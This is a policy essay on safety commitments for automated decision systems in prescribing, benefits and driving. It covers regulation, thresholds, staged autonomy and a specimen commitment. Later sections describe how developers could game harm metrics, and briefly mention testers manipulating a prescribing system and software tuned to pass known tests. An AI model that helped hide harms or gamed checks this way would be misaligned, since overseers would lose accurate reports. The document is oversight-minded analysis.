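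The method also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. This is true if the developer counts only wrong automatic renewals, but may not be if the count includes patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor, since referring more cases makes the wait longer. And because the limit is an average, a 1% error rate could mean wrong decisions for half of a group that makes up 2% of patients and none for anyone else. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this but requires enough reviewed cases from each.

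The most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones, or more exactly that the next case could just as likely have appeared anywhere among them. This assumption would fail if a drug got a new safety warning, if the system were used in a state with older patients, or if patients learned which answers get a renewal. Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state judged that its safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary users. Recalculating the threshold every month from recent cases helps when patients change gradually, but not when a regulator announces that a common drug is dangerous. The pharmacy then has to stop automatic renewals of that drug the same day, whatever the scores are.

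## Writing the commitment and acting when it is broken

A pharmacy can stop its system on the day a drug warning is issued only if someone has already decided which events require a stop and who can order one. A safety commitment records these decisions before the system is put into use, along with how much harm the system may cause, what it must never do and how outsiders will check that the commitment is kept.

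### One score or separate conditions

A regulator could combine everything it cares about into one score. Suppose it adds the average number of serious harms a year to 1% of the average in the worst 1% of years, and prefers the system with the lowest total. System A causes about 50 unrelated harms a year. System C usually causes 8, but has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that causes 2,000 more.

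| | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms a year | 50 | 28 |
| Average in the worst 1% of years | about 70 | about 2,010 |
| Score | 50.7 | 48.1 |

C wins because its good ordinary years make up for its disasters. A would win if the worst years were weighted slightly more heavily, above about 1.1%. A developer who knows the weights can also look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may be to improve performance on routine cases and leave the dangerous fault unfixed.

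When the conditions are separate, a system has to meet every limit. Under the earlier limits of 60 harms a year on average and 200 in the worst 1% of years, A passes and C fails, however few harms C causes in an ordinary year.

Under separate conditions, a system can fail even though almost everyone would prefer it to one that passes. For example, a system that averaged 59 harms, with 199 in its worst years, would pass, while one that averaged 10, with 201 in its worst years, would fail. A regulator can allow exceptions for narrow failures, as long as it publishes its reasons. It can also use a score to choose among systems that meet the conditions.

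### Koopman and Widen's six conditions

Koopman and Widen set out six conditions for automated vehicles and suggested they might be a template for other safety-critical automation. The right-hand column shows one way to adapt them to a benefits agency.

| Automated vehicle | Benefits system |
|---|---|
| Less total harm than human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions | Fewer serious harms than officials with the same records and the same mix of claims |
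| As little risk transfer as possible, and none onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups | No listed group worse off than under officials |
| Almost no negligent driving, and competent defensive driving | Almost no decisions without notice or reasons, and checks for implausible data from other agencies |
| Conformance with the industry's own safety standards | A documented search for hazards, which outsiders review |
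| No unreasonable risk in any particular behaviour | No rule with a serious fault that the agency could cheaply fix |
| Attention to ethics and equity, including transparency and accountability | Published results, and an agency that takes responsibility for its software |

The fourth condition is there because crash statistics arrive late. Industry standards require engineers to look for hazards, including common-cause failures, before a vehicle carries anyone. Koopman and Widen pointed out that the main standards for automated vehicles don't dictate which technology to use, though companies often complain that standards stifle innovation.

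The sixth condition includes a rule against making anyone a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. An official who has to approve 300 software decisions an hour is in this position, because her name is on every decision even though she can't examine them properly.

A list like this faces two serious objections. One is that it delays useful systems. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. A regulator can reduce the delay by checking some conditions, such as conformance with standards, from documents and testing others during a limited launch.

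The other objection is that the list gives regulators too much discretion. Phrases such as "vanishingly small" and "minimized" have no threshold, so a hostile regulator could reject any system and a friendly one could approve any. Koopman and Widen might reply that American regulators already act on particular defects and seldom on overall crash rates, so a developer has to satisfy them on each behaviour anyway. That explains why a single average isn't enough, but it doesn't make the conditions clearer. The regulator should publish a pass mark for each condition where it can, decide by a deadline, and name the condition that a rejected system failed so that the developer can appeal.

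### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules in June 2026. One is a binding regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt, change or ignore.

The binding regulation, number 185, is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

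Manufacturers will have to present a safety case and run an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also monitor vehicles in service and report significant safety events. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority judges the safety case under the binding regulation, and other participating countries recognise its approval.

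The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes requirements from the draft template such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and notes that the text sets no quantitative level of performance. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

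Even the standard of comparison is partly up to the manufacturer. Proposed official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, with no single approach presumed better. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a similar feature in an earlier EU draft, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it.

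ETSC's objection is particularly strong where countries recognise each other's approvals, because a manufacturer can apply to whichever authority accepts the weakest argument. The case for flexibility is that a detailed test written in 2026 might suit today's software but miss faults in later versions. A compromise would be to let manufacturers choose their methods but hold them all to the same comparator and limits.

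Officials are already looking for gaps in the regulation. A British paper from September found requirements with no specific provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In October, the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a plan that would have been useful when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

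### What American regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well software drives. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA can investigate a dangerous behaviour and seek a recall.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP. Companies would have submitted independent safety assessments and reported regularly, after certain events and when they updated their systems. In return, they might have received exemptions from some vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, the same week as the UN vote. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency expected few companies to join. An industry group had warned that the reporting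 burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. The council was probably right, because companies can avoid the burden of a voluntary programme by staying out, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

NHTSA is working on tests of particular driving abilities. According to its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the tests should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and accompanied by measures that predict and track safety. The agency scheduled its first request for comments for October 2026. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards.

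A repeatable test limits a regulator's discretion and lets outsiders check the result. But developers also know what to prepare for, so their software could learn to stop for the exact school bus on the test track and still drive past one with a broken light. To guard against this, testers can vary the scene and keep some versions secret, as long as every developer faces cases of similar difficulty.

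### Laws on hiring, credit and benefits

The EU's AI Act covers many decisions about people's lives that vehicle law doesn't. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or decides who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 9, a developer must manage risks throughout the system's life so that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are both "acceptable".

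Requiring both is sensible, for the reason Koopman's thought experiments illustrated. But the Act doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable or require a comparison with human decisions. A hiring system could therefore pass or fail regardless of whether it is fairer than recruiters. For most of the listed uses, the developer also assesses its own compliance, although national authorities can check afterwards.

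These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for hiring, credit and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to describe how developers can comply. Until the duties apply, people in the EU rely mainly on other laws, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions.

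Arizona has taken a simpler approach to health insurance. Under HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, a medical director must review each case individually and exercise independent judgement before an insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. The law forbids insurers to leave such refusals to software, though it guarantees no particular error rate.

The review is meaningful only if the doctor has enough time to do it. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a piece sponsored by a healthcare software company, compares approval at the end of a long queue to an autopen, a machine that copies signatures. If software recommends 2,000 refusals a day and ten doctors each work eight hours, they have an average of 2.4 minutes per case. An inspector could check how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software.

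| Rule | What the developer or user promises | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful person's | An approval authority, before sale |
| US federal vehicle standards | Equipment and crash protection that meet the standards | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to act later |
| EU AI Act, Article 9, from December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits | Acceptable risk from each hazard and overall | Usually the developer, with national authorities able to check later |
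| Arizona HB 2175 | Individual medical review before certain refusals | A medical director in each case, with regulators able to check the insurer |

### Giving permission in stages

An authority can approve a system for a small operating domain and expand that domain as evidence accumulates. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight vehicle standards. Hunton (2026) reports that the agency can issue operating authorisations that expand as the company's technology matures.

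In medicine, the equivalent of a road map is a list of permitted drugs, patients and actions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system that may refill stable adults' existing prescriptions for non-controlled maintenance drugs for up to 90 days. It may not start a new prescription or change a dose.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed five levels of autonomy for clinical systems. The examples here apply them to prescriptions:

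| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Lists a drug's interactions |
| A1 | Gives advice | Suggests renewing the drug |
| A2 | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Fills in the renewal for a doctor to approve |
| A3 | Acts alone within set limits | Renews the drug if recent blood tests are normal |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts it over time | Adjusts doses over several months |

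The most important boundary is between A2 and A3, where the system no longer needs a person's approval for each case. Only A3 and A4 involve consequential automated decisions. Utah's prescription pilot would cross that boundary when doctors began checking renewals after they were issued instead of before, so the evidence should be strongest at that point.

Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to each task and action rather than to a whole product, so the same software could renew a blood-pressure drug at A3 and only give advice about blood thinners. They treat greater autonomy as optional, so a system that works well at A2 can stay there. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests four reasons to require closer review of a task: severe harm, little time or chance to reverse a mistake, uncertain or conflicting information, and a particular danger of unfair treatment.

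Permission should also be easy to reduce. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes the association's October 2026 framework as saying that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Liu and Liu propose controls that include withholding an action, moving it to a lower level or suspending it when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

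Those conditions can change even when the software doesn't. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an unchanged system can become unsuitable as a patient's situation changes. For example, some blood-pressure drugs are safe for a woman until she becomes pregnant, when they are dangerous to the fetus. The system's permission to renew them automatically should end as soon as her record shows a pregnancy, and the system should ask before each renewal whether she is pregnant.

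When the software changes, the developer should test it again before release. Replaying past cases shows which decisions the update would alter, and reviewers can concentrate on those. Because an update that fixes one fault may bring back another, the tests should include every type of case that led to an earlier suspension, plus some new ones. A small release can then reveal problems that past cases didn't.

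Authorities need warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. A European Commission presentation to the UN group tested several on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which indicated higher risk in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. An alarm based on this measure could justify an inquiry but not a suspension by itself, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false.

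### A specimen commitment

Suppose a benefits agency reviews a million claims a year. Its officials cause 100 serious harms and its proposed system would cause about 50. The agency and the developer could sign the following commitment:

| Element | Promise |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Routine reviews of existing claims. Officials decide all cases of suspected fraud. |
| Serious harm | An error, including a failure to act, that costs a claimant at least half of her payment for 30 days or more |
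| Comparator | Officials with the same records and the same mix of claims, who cause 100 serious harms per million |
| Margin | At most 75 serious harms per million at launch, and at most 40 four years later |
| Tail limit | An average of at most 200 serious harms in the worst 1% of years. No update decides more than 5% of cases until officials have checked its results. |
| Forbidden conduct | Stopping a payment without notice, reasons and a chance to appeal, or treating silence as evidence of fraud |
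| Group floor | No listed group suffers more serious harm than it did under officials |
| Evidence | At most 40 serious errors in a trial of 700,000 decisions that affect nobody |
| Triggers | An inquiry after 20 serious harms in a quarter, a return to officials after four in a day, and suspension of the affected type of case after any forbidden act |

The agency expects a 50% reduction in serious errors but sets the starting margin at 25% so that a trial can demonstrate it. During the trial, the software decides the same cases as the officials, but the agency acts only on the officials' decisions. The software passes if it makes 40 or fewer serious errors in 700,000 decisions. If its true rate is 75 per million, which would only just meet the margin, it has about a 5% chance of passing. If its true rate is 50 per million, as the agency expects, it has about an 80% chance.

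The trial takes about eight and a half months. Independent reviewers examine every case where the software and the official disagree, and a random sample of cases where they agree, because both can be wrong. The system then decides 5% of cases for three months and 25% for six months before it takes over the rest. At 5%, the expected number of serious harms is below one, so that stage mainly tests whether letters arrive, claimants understand them and appeals work.

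The later limit of 40 per million matches the rate of the more careful half of the officials. The two affordable changes would reduce the system's rate to about 30. Proving that the rate is below 40 would then take about 2.3 million decisions, which leaves the developer more than a year and a half to make the changes.

Nobody could verify the tail limit from a few years of records, so the commitment adds the 5% rule on updates. If officials catch a faulty update at that stage, the year's total should be about 150 harms, below the limit of 200.

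The group floor also has to start with weaker proof. For a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, the trial includes 70,000 decisions. Five or fewer serious errors among them would show, with about 95% confidence, that the group's serious error rate is at most about 1.5 times its rate under officials. The agency would need about 2 million decisions to show that the group is no worse off. It would need even more for smaller groups, so it should watch their complaints and successful appeals from the first day.

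The triggers have to catch real failures without constant false alarms. A system that still causes 50 harms a year would cause 20 or more in a given quarter only about 3% of the time, compared with about 87% for one that had become as dangerous as the officials. Four harms on one day would happen by chance about once in 200 years, so they almost certainly have a common cause. Three would happen by chance about once every seven years, which is too often to justify a full shutdown, but they still warrant some phone calls.

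If an agency suspends an AI system, it needs another way to handle the cases. For a system that decides a million claims a year, suspending a tenth of the work requires 50 officials if each can review 2,000 claims a year. An agency that has dismissed all its reviewers will be tempted to keep a dangerous system running. The commitment should therefore require the agency to keep enough trained staff for a partial suspension and to have a plan for a total one, such as continuing everyone's payments at the current level for a month.

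Someone outside the developer should have the authority to order the suspension, and the developer should have a quick way to appeal. The system should return to use only after the developer has found the cause and the corrected version has passed tests on similar cases. It should then start again at 5%, because a repair can fail. Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones again after a recall.

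### How developers can keep the numbers and break the promise

A harm rate needs a denominator, and developers often control it. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a year and starts causing 90 serious harms, above its limit of 75. The developer could count another million automatic address changes as decisions, and the rate would fall to 45 per million. If the developer publishes no denominator, outsiders can't calculate a rate. Missing details can be just as damaging. Koopman and Widen noted in 2024 that companies had crash locations removed from public federal reports as business secrets, which makes it hard to compare a robotaxi with people driving on the same streets.

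The definition of a harm can also change. If the agency changes "30 days or more" to "60 days or more", 40 of the 90 harms might disappear from the count without any claimant being paid sooner. The agency may have a good reason for the change, but it should also apply the new definition to the officials' old record and publish results under both definitions for at least a year.

Operators can also put incidents in a category that doesn't count. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car, predicted that the car would turn off, and stopped in the car's lane when it did not. Several people were injured, and the company argued that the crash should not count against its safety record because the other driver was more at fault. A benefits agency could similarly record a wrongly stopped payment as the claimant's failure to send a document. Counting every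 claimant who wrongly lost money, whoever was to blame, would be the agency's equivalent of counting all crashes.

Suspension triggers increase the temptation to hide harms, because the developer has most to gain from disputing the harm that would trigger suspension. Independent reviewers should therefore classify incidents, and the penalty for hiding one should be worse than the consequences of reporting it. Auditors should also check complaints, where hidden harms are likely to be easier to find than in a random sample of decisions. Suppose the developer hides ten harms in a million decisions. A random check of 5,000 decisions would have only about a 5% chance of finding any. If all ten people complained, and there were 2,000 complaints, a random check of 600 complaints would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the harms.

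A developer can meet its target without falsifying any data by having its system refuse hard cases. Suppose 100,000 of the million claims are hard and account for 60 of the 100 harms officials cause. The system sends all of these to officials and causes 36 harms in the other 900,000. The developer could advertise 64% fewer harms, but officials caused only 40 harms in those same 900,000 claims, so the real improvement is 10%.

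Referring hard cases to staff is often right, but the people referred may suffer if the agency has cut its staff. If longer waits raise the harm among them from 60 to 75, total harm rises to 111, more than before the agency bought the system. The agency should therefore publish how many cases the system refers and how long those claimants wait. It should also count harm to everyone who needed a decision, whether the system or a person made it.
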